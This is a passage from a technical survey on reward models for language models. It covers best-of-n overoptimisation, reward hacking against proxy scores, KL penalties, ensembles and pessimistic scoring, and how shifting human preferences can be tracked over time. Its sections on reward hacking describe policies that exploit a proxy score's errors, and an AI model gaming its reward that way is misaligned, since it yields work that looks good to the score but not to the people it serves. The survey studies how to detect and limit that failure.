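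If the score's errors vary more on bad responses than on good ones, selecting by score can be worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, the score ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly, but adding candidates made the selected response worse.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the harm begins for problems with checkable answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean $\mu_w$ and a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. If both are normal, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

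$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 candidates. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, it happens at about 3,000. The formula is therefore very sensitive to small errors in its inputs, and it gives only a rough scale for n, not its best value.

### Overoptimisation curves

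Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as selection becomes stronger. Human labels were too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs, then optimised responses for the proxy score and checked them with the gold score.

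They measured the distance from the original policy by KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over responses from the new policy. For best-of-n selection it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

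Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning each have their own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means an earlier decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't hold for very small $d$.

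The gold score rose with the proxy score at first, then fell. If the errors had been normal and independent of quality, it would have kept rising. The researchers attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. More data also helped, but proxies of any size barely beat guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training for four passes over the same data was no better than training for one, although using four times as much data did improve results. A larger policy gained less than a smaller one because it started from a higher gold score, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

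Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. The experiment also measured agreement with a single gold reward model built on the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies, so any mistake the gold model shared with the proxies would have counted as quality.

### Later tests of the curves

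*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$, essentially the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a best-of-n test with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimisation was greater when the proxy was trained on less data or noisier labels. In some runs, the true score fell from the start.

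Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy can do no better than choose the best relevant one. The highest of $m$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log m}$. Moving further from the original policy therefore stops helping once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons.

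Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data size with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The returns clearly diminish, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ is hard to distinguish from $\log M$. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

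Gui and colleagues used existing data to check whether selecting responses by score does harm. The data covered 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were at least as likely to be correct as the average response. The six exceptions were all in code generation, where choosing the best of 32 programs by InternLM2-7B's scores lowered the share of correct programs by 17.1 percentage points compared with choosing at random. With the much larger Nemotron-340B, the drop was 7.6 points. Serious failures seem rare with up to 32 candidates, but these results don't rule them out in larger searches.

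### Pairwise accuracy and reward variance

Pairwise accuracy gives equal weight to every test pair, while best-of-n selection depends on the highest scores. With 64 candidates, the selected candidate comes from the top 1% of the score distribution 47% of the time. Yano and colleagues show that going from one candidate to two helps exactly when the score ranks a correct answer above a wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, the result depends on the tails, which have little effect on pairwise accuracy.

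Still, accuracy can be a useful warning when researchers measure it on the right responses. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on n would help. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a measure of correctness among the top scores reached 0.983, and ranking accuracy on the same pool of responses 0.972. A fixed test set may therefore be weak mostly because its responses usually come from other models.

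In reinforcement learning, the size of the score gaps matters as well as the order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the scores among responses that the policy generates for one prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such responses. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same score, the policy improves slowly, even if their order is perfect. The paper proves that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

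To test this, the researchers used ArmoRM as the true score and trained five reward models on its labels. The models differed in how many prompts had pairs generated by the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, instead of pairs from UltraFeedback. The researchers also compressed the gaps between the true scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale because multiplying them by a constant would change the variance.

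| Score | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True score | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True score, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

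The compressed score ordered every pair correctly but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate scores did. This is the clearest evidence for the effect of variance, because compression changed only the gaps between scores. Early in training, one of the learned scores improved true quality faster than the true score did.

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because there were only a handful of scores and one of them was the compressed score, which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned scores and sometimes fell.

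In a second experiment with four published reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true quality. The best reward model also differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all policies. Variance doesn't matter in this way in best-of-n selection, where a perfectly accurate score is always optimal.

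### Training on pairs and ratings together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, try to make the score itself harder to exploit. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, describes a network with two output layers, or heads. One gives an ordinary preference score. The other predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

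$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(w \cdot f(x, y_c) - w \cdot f(x, y_r)\big) + \big\|W f(x', y') - r\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the list of features that both heads use, $w$ and $W$ are the heads' weights, and $r$ is the list of ratings for response $y'$ to prompt $x'$. The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. Training on separate ratings favors features that distinguish correctness from length even when training on the pairs doesn't, which may be why the second head helps.

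To test behavior under distribution shift, Zhang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Skywork's pairs and HelpSteer2's ratings. They then took prompts from another collection, Unified-Feedback, and scored the responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on that collection. With the joint model, the gold score kept rising in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n selection with up to 405 candidates. With GRM, a competing method that adds a text-generation loss, the gold score rose in reinforcement learning but fell in best-of-n selection.

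Averaging a pairwise model and a separately trained rating model worked well in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n selection it did worse than the pairwise model alone, apparently because the rating model was weak. When the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model instead of Gemma, the plain pairwise model showed no clear overoptimisation under the same shift, although the joint model still brought a larger gain.

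The researchers also measured the Gemma models' average accuracy on RewardBench after training on two amounts of preference data.

| Method | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pairwise loss | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Ensemble of three models | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| GRM, best version | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Joint training, preference head | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The joint model also learned from rated responses, about 20,000 in the smaller experiment and 240,000 in the larger. The plain model had no such data, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from joint training rather than the extra data. Every method scored below 50% on the Chat Hard category.

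The rating head gained even more. With Mistral and 40,000 pairs, its average RewardBench score rose from 66.0 to 79.9. The method needs only one pass through the network per response, but it requires someone to supply the ratings.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty is the usual way to limit how far reinforcement learning moves a policy from the original. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it had a similar effect to stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty that is too strong also prevents real improvements.

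Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original policy writes a worthless response with probability one in a million, and the reward model gives it a score of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average score, even if the other 99% of responses don't improve. The resulting KL divergence is only 0.08, less than half that from choosing the better of two responses.

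Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such extreme scores when the reward model Starling 7B scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model; the scores looked roughly normal. However, Starling 7B was one of the models that made code selection worse in Gui and colleagues' test. The distribution of scores alone can't show whether the highest-scoring responses are good.

### Ensembles, pessimistic scores and softer selection

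An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models or takes the lowest. Averaging four models with independent errors would halve the error's standard deviation. In the best-of-16 example with an error of 2, that would raise the gain from 0.79 back to 1.25. But models trained on the same pairs tend to learn the same shortcuts. If half of the error variance is common to the models, averaging four raises the gain only to 0.94, and averaging more cannot raise it above 1.02.

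*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble of three models raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.0 point with the smaller dataset and 2.8 points with the larger. Training and running three models takes about three times as much compute as one.

A pessimistic score subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so an unfamiliar response needs a higher original score to be selected. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies this penalty in best-of-n selection with a single reward model, which it doesn't retrain, and so avoids the extra compute of an ensemble. Pessimism can help only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the errors are large, and it may also reject good responses just because they are unusual.

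Another option is soft best-of-n selection, which relies less on the top score by picking a response at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be picked. On the six combinations where high scores were misleading, Gui and colleagues found that it raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points over ordinary best-of-32 selection. Limiting n did equally well, but over all 65 combinations both methods gained less than 1 point. Choosing the limit also requires responses with known correctness.

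The problem also occurs in models that control robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that larger searches were more likely to select overrated actions. Soft selection helped modestly, but no single setting was best for both safety and task performance.

### New comparisons from the current policy

The remedies above limit the use of a score or make it more cautious, but new comparisons between the current policy's responses can correct it, as Christiano and colleagues found with robots and Atari games. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning curve to calculate the possible benefit. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score would be $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single stage. They assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in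 every stage and that the distances add up, and they didn't test the result.

Razin and colleagues' reward models provide more direct evidence. Replacing all the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from the policy raised accuracy on the policy's responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback responses from 76.2% to 63.0%. Replacing half of them raised accuracy on the policy's responses to 64.0% and barely lowered it on UltraFeedback. Mixing old and new pairs therefore looks better, at least when the policy's responses may change again.

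In this experiment, the pairs came only from the initial policy, and a reward model labeled them. In practice, a stronger model or people have to judge new pairs in each round, and those pairs become less representative of the policy's outputs as training changes the policy.

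## Why a static score falls behind changing preferences

A static score $s(x, y)$ depends on the prompt and the response but not on the date, so the difference in score between two responses is the same every year. If people preferred A last year and prefer B now, no single difference fits both years, and training on both years' comparisons fits an average of the two. This problem doesn't arise when only the policy's responses change, because the old comparisons remain true and new ones can correct the score for the latest responses.

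### Ten periods and one score gap

Suppose a company collects the same number of comparisons between responses A and B in each of ten periods. In periods 1 to 7, 80% of people prefer A. Tastes then change, and in periods 8 to 10 only 30% do. Over all ten periods, the share who prefer A is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.3}{10} = 0.65$$

The logistic loss is lowest when the gap equals the log-odds of this share, $\log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62$. The score therefore ranks A above B, although 70% of people now prefer B. The right gap was 1.39 in the early periods and is −0.85 now, so 0.62 is wrong for every period. With only one pair, the Bradley–Terry model still fits the pooled data exactly, so the problem does not show up in the training loss.

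More old data makes the error worse. With ten times as many comparisons from periods 1 to 7, A's share rises to 78% and the gap to 1.26. With ten times as many from every period, the gap stays at 0.62, and the company estimates it more precisely. New data collected at the same rate as before corrects the error slowly. If 30% of people still prefer A, A's score stays ahead until period 18, the eleventh period after the change.

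A larger model can fit more complicated patterns in prompts and responses, but its inputs for this pair are the same in periods 1 and 10, so it gives the same scores in both. Size could help only if the prompts indicated the date, for example by mentioning a recent event. Adding the date as an input, as *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) does, lets the score gap differ between periods.

A larger target margin widens the wrong response's lead. With a target margin of 1 inside the logistic loss, the gap that minimizes the loss rises from 0.62 to 1.08.

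A test set from the same ten periods would not reveal this problem. If the company sets aside a random share of its comparisons, 65% of them favour A. The score picks A and is right 65% of the time, which matches its predicted probability, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Its errors could also be mistaken for ordinary disagreement between people. On today's comparisons, the same score is right only 30% of the time. Sorting the test pairs by date would show the drop in accuracy.

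### Drift, noise and a changed mix of people

A score can lose accuracy on recent comparisons even when no one's preferences have changed. People may answer carelessly, new items may be harder to rank, or the company may have attracted customers with different tastes. The table shows the pattern each cause usually produces when researchers repeatedly ask about the same two items.

| Cause | Share who prefer A to B | The same person, asked again |
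|---|---|---|
| Noisy answers | Steady, or moves towards 50% | Switches in both directions |
| New items | Steady | Gives the same answer |
| Changed mix of people | Moves | Gives the same answer |
| Preference drift | Moves | Switches, mostly in one direction |

If the mix of annotators changes, the share of answers favoring A can fall from 80% to 30% without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one group prefers A 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the first group shrinks from 87.5% of the annotators to 25%, the share falls from 80% to 30%. Carelessness alone can't explain a fall this large, because random answers pull the share towards 50% and never past it.

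The ten-period example produces the same counts, and therefore the same score, as a population that always splits 65 to 35 or one indecisive person who picks A 65% of the time. Telling these causes apart requires repeated pairs, dates and some way to recognise the same person.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat these cases as one problem. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the model. If $z$ is the hidden context, the data show only an average over it:

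$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[O(A, B, z)\big]$$

Here $O$ is 1 if a person in context $z$ prefers A, 0 if they prefer B, and ½ if they are indifferent. The same formula applies whether the context is the date, the annotator's identity or a lapse of attention. Their example with people is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention it less, even to students who need it.

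Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry training ranks items by their Borda count, a voting rule that uses each item's average chance of beating the others. This ranking can differ from the majority's choice on a pair. Suppose everyone ranks three items B, C, A for four months, then A, B, C for the next six. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and everyone now prefers A. But B always beats C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall, A wins only 60%, and the score puts B first. The result would be the same for a single survey in which 40% of people hold the first ranking and 60% the second.

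Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each item instead of a single number. On a dataset that mixed comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, this method detected that some context was missing. But a wide range doesn't identify the missing context, which could as easily be the date as the annotator.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

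People who want different things can say so in their prompts, and one score can then rank a different response first for each of them. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests how well reward models use such statements. Its benchmark has 1,097 instances, each with four responses to the same task in different styles. Each response has its own prompt, describing a situation where that response is the best of the four. When the task is to define armed robbery, one situation requires a precise legal definition and another requires an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, which are used to test whether the wording matters.

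A score that always ranked the four responses in the same order, whatever the stated preference, would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best response 25% of the time. Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models, including the four below. The last column shows how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all wordings |
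|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, used as a verifier | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |

The highest accuracies in the benchmark are 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on choosing the best of four responses. The models clearly use the stated preference, but they miss the best of the four about half the time. The two large language models are nearly as accurate as the specialised reward model, but their rankings usually change when somebody rewords the prompt.

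The preference is in the prompt, so a static score could get every pair right, and none of these errors comes from averaging over hidden context. They suggest that adding a missing input only partly solves the problem, because the model also has to learn to use it. The benchmark covers only differences in style, such as formality and length. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and real users may describe what they want less clearly.

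### Changed answers about kidney patients

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked the same people the same questions several times. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in random order so that people wouldn't recognise the repeated cases. Sessions were about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only this group.

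On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed it least often when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The models from two sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Splitting the participants at the median on both measures gave 147 people with steady answers and steady models, and 153 who were unsteady on both. (The other 104 were unsteady on only one.)

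To measure how this affects a learned score, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate Bradley–Terry network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. When they instead trained one language model on everyone's answers, the gap shrank to 5 points, but only because that model did worse for every group.

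Noise alone could produce a difference of this size. Suppose that when a case is repeated, one person picks the same patient 95% of the time and another 80% of the time. Neither person's preferences drift, but even a perfect model is wrong about the first person 5% of the time and about the second 20% of the time.

A better test of drift is to train on one session and predict the later ones. For the least stable group, error rose with the number of comparisons since training in three of four tests. In the fourth, which trained on session 2, the rise narrowly missed statistical significance. The rises were modest. If the paper's regressions use natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in comparisons since training was associated with a rise in error of 0.7 to 5.3 percentage points. For the most stable group, the rise was 0.5 to 2.5 points, and after training on session 2 its error rose faster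 than the least stable group's.

Some of this pattern also comes from how people were grouped. People entered the least stable group partly because the models from their different sessions differed, so a model from one session will predict their later sessions badly.

Even where the change is real, its cause is unclear. Participants with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or grown tired and taken a shortcut. Either explanation would produce the same choices, but whether to update the score depends on the cause. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

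The repeated cases could help separate drift from noise. Carelessness should cause about as many switches within a session as between sessions, while drift should add switches between sessions. The paper's stability measure pools switches within and between sessions.

The study was also short. Participants who finished all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, so the results can't show how preferences change over years. The participants were members of the public judging hypothetical patients, and doctors making real decisions might be more consistent.

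### Outdated preferences in long conversations

Unlike a static score, a language model that reads a user's past conversations can draw on evidence that a preference has changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such changes. For this test, language models wrote six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, about 163,000 tokens per user. Life events change some of the users' preferences during that time. One user, a restaurant owner, first likes emotional support through stories and later wants step-by-step plans. The conversation about the life event behind this change never names the new preference.

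In each of the benchmark's 4,245 questions, a model picks which of five responses suits the user now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses usually matches the old preference. The 25 models tested averaged 26.3%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers kept only questions that five models all got wrong without the history, which removed questions where the obvious-looking response is correct.

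If wrong answers were spread evenly, 25% of them would match the outdated preference. The actual share was 29.2%, and it was above 25% for all 25 models. Three models wrote the conversations, and almost all of the excess comes from those written by o3, where the share was 38.2%. The share was 25.7% for conversations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for those by Gemini 3 Flash.

The gap in accuracy is more consistent. Models scored 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, and the gap ranged from 2.5 to 2.9 points across the three sets. They also got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their errors have little to do with drift.

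A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues isolates the change better by keeping, for 200 questions, only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user states the new preference raised these scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. The models could often use the change when the user stated it, but were worse at inferring it from events.

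People seem able to infer a person's new preference from their old one and a conversation. At least two of the three annotators picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. However, they saw the old preference and the relevant conversation directly, and chose between short labels instead of full responses.

To make the simulated changes realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described an event they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. Two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least 3 points on a seven-point scale after 17.5% of the events that went ahead, and by at least 2 points after 45.7%.

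The figures reflect real people's preferences, but they include ordinary inconsistency in how people use a rating scale. Comparing them with rating changes unrelated to the event would show how much the event contributed. The sample is also unusual, since 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

### Film ratings and chatbot votes over longer periods

Recommendation data cover longer periods. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analysed more than 100 million dated ratings by about 480,000 Netflix customers from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. Each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so the test could reveal changes over time that a random split would hide. Models that allowed for these changes predicted the test ratings better than any earlier published method.

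Only part of the change in ratings over time reflects a change in taste. In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6, which lecture slides from UC San Diego attribute to a new interface. Adding 0.2 stars to every rating would not change anyone's order of preference. Older films also receive higher ratings, which may reflect who chooses to watch them. Koren adds that household members often share an account, so the account's taste can seem to change when a different person uses it.

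*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separates some of these explanations using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose the better one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. It covers 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024, all on pairs of models that hadn't changed.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Over the whole sample, it averaged 17.1%. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Changes in the language, subject or difficulty of the prompts did not account for the rise. Neither did a changed mix of voters, because the share also rose by 2.30 points a month when the same voter judged the same pair of models again. (The researchers recognise voters by network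 address, so some "voters" are probably several people.)

People became harder to satisfy, but they didn't change which model they preferred. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes with a winner showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

This favors pairwise training, because if standards rise equally for both responses, their scores fall together and the gap stays the same. A comparison from 2023 would still hold in 2024, even if labels rating single responses as good or bad had gone out of date. These voters stayed within the first seven periods of the ten-period example.

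The flat trend covers less than eight months, though, and it describes whole models rather than particular responses. A win rate could stay steady while preferences change in ways that cancel out, such as voters coming to like long answers less for simple questions and more for hard ones.

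## Updating scores as preferences change

In the ten-period example, A still has the highest score because seven periods of outdated comparisons outweigh three periods of current ones. The simplest fix is to change how much each comparison counts, while keeping the same model and loss.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

A sliding window ignores comparisons older than a fixed limit. Exponential discounting keeps them all but shrinks their weight by a constant factor each period. Both methods multiply the logistic loss for comparison $i$, which comes from period $t_i$, by a weight $w_i$:

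$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i w_i \log \sigma(\Delta_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T - t_i < W \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{or} \quad w_i = \gamma^{\,T - t_i}$$

Here $T$ is the current period, $W$ is the length of the window and $\gamma$ is the discount. A window assumes that preferences held steady for the last $W$ periods and that earlier comparisons are irrelevant. Discounting assumes that comparisons become less relevant at the same constant rate, regardless of the pair or the judge.

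With a discount of 0.7, period 10 has a weight of 1, period 9 has 0.7, and period 1 has only 0.04. The last three periods now carry 68% of the weight instead of 30%, and the estimated share who prefer A falls from 65% to

$$\frac{2.19 \times 0.3 + 1.05 \times 0.8}{3.24} = 0.46$$

The score now correctly ranks B first, but its gap is −0.15 when it should be −0.85. At the end of period 9, the same discount would have put A at 53%, so the correction takes three periods instead of eleven.

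Shrinking the weights also makes the estimate noisier. A common measure of what the weighted data are worth is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_t w_t\right)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

which gives about 5.4 periods here. The weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 5.4 equally weighted periods. The table shows how the two problems trade off. The typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the true 30%, in percentage points, and it includes both the bias from old data and random variation.

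| Weighting | Estimate for A | Data worth, in periods | Typical error, 10 comparisons per period | Typical error, 100 per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 10 | 35.3 | 35.0 |
| Discount 0.9 | 59% | 9.2 | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| Discount 0.7 | 46% | 5.4 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Discount 0.5 | 36% | 3.0 | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Discount 0.3 | 31% | 1.9 | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Last three periods only | 30% | 3.0 | 8.4 | 2.6 |

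With 10 comparisons per period, lowering the discount below 0.5 doesn't help, because the extra noise cancels the gain. With 100, a discount of 0.3 is clearly better, so a company with more data can forget old comparisons faster. The three-period window does best, but only because it happens to start exactly when tastes changed. A five-period window would give a tie, and a six-period window would put A ahead.

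If tastes hadn't changed, discounting would only do harm. With 80% preferring A throughout and 10 comparisons per period, a discount of 0.5 raises the random error from 4.0 to 7.3 points. The harm is probably greatest on close pairs. Keswani and colleagues found that participants gave less stable answers when their own fitted scores for the two kidney patients were close. With a steep discount, a few recent and fairly arbitrary answers decide the order of such pairs.

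To choose a discount, the company could train on periods 1 to 9 with several discounts, measure the loss on period 10, and repeat this for other cut-off dates. The split has to be by date because a random test set would favour no discount. Even then, the test only finds the discount that suited the recent past. In period 7 it would have shown no benefit from discounting, so the company would have been slow to react in period 8.

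### Scores that move from period to period

Weighting still produces a single set of scores, meant for the present. A dynamic Bradley–Terry model gives every item a separate score $s_t$ for each period, and the probability of preferring A in period $t$ is $\sigma(s_t(A) - s_t(B))$. If the periods were unrelated, the scores for period 10 would rest on a tenth of the data. The model therefore needs an assumption about how scores move, usually that they move slowly. One way to build this in is to penalise changes between neighbouring periods:

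$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(s_{t_i}(A_i) - s_{t_i}(B_i)\big) + \lambda \sum_t \sum_y \big(s_{t+1}(y) - s_t(y)\big)^2$$

Here $A_i$ is the preferred item in comparison $i$, and $y$ runs over all items. With $\lambda = 0$, the gap in period 10 is estimated from that period alone and is −0.85. A very large $\lambda$ keeps the scores constant and gives the static gap of 0.62. With values in between, each period's scores also depend on data from neighbouring periods. This suits gradual drift, but when preferences change suddenly, as they do after period 7, the fitted scores start moving too early and finish too late. Unlike discounting, the model also produces a history of the scores, which helps to date the change.

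The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, updates ratings after every game and stores no history. If A beats B, then

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(1 - P), \qquad R_B \leftarrow R_B - K(1 - P), \qquad P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the ratings gave to A's win. Apart from the scale, this is one gradient step on the logistic loss, with the ratings themselves as the weights. The step size $K$ never shrinks, so new results gradually wash out old ones. Elo assumes that one step size suits every item, however many comparisons it has had.

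Suppose A leads B by 241 points, which matches the 80% preference for A in the early periods. When that share falls to 30%, B draws level after about 11 comparisons on average with $K = 32$, and about 22 with $K = 16$. But the lead also fluctuates more with the larger $K$. Once it has settled near its new value of −147 points, its standard deviation is about 76 points with $K = 32$ and 53 with $K = 16$.

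The statistician Mark Glickman's Glicko system gives each rating $r$ its own uncertainty, the rating deviation RD. While an item goes without comparisons, its RD grows:

$$\text{RD} \leftarrow \min\left(350,\ \sqrt{\text{RD}^2 + c^2}\right), \qquad r \leftarrow r + \frac{q\,g}{1/\text{RD}^2 + 1/d^2}\,(o - P)$$

The first formula applies once per period and the second after a comparison. The outcome $o$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $q$ is $\ln(10)/400$, $g$ reduces the effect of a result against an opponent with an uncertain rating, and $1/d^2$ measures how informative the comparison is. If two items have equal ratings and the opponent's RD is 50, a win adds about 7 points to an item with an RD of 50 and about 86 points to an item with an RD of 200. With $c = 34.6$, ten idle periods raise an RD of 50 to about 120, so the next result changes the item's rating more. The method assumes that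 every item's strength drifts at random at the same rate, set by $c$.

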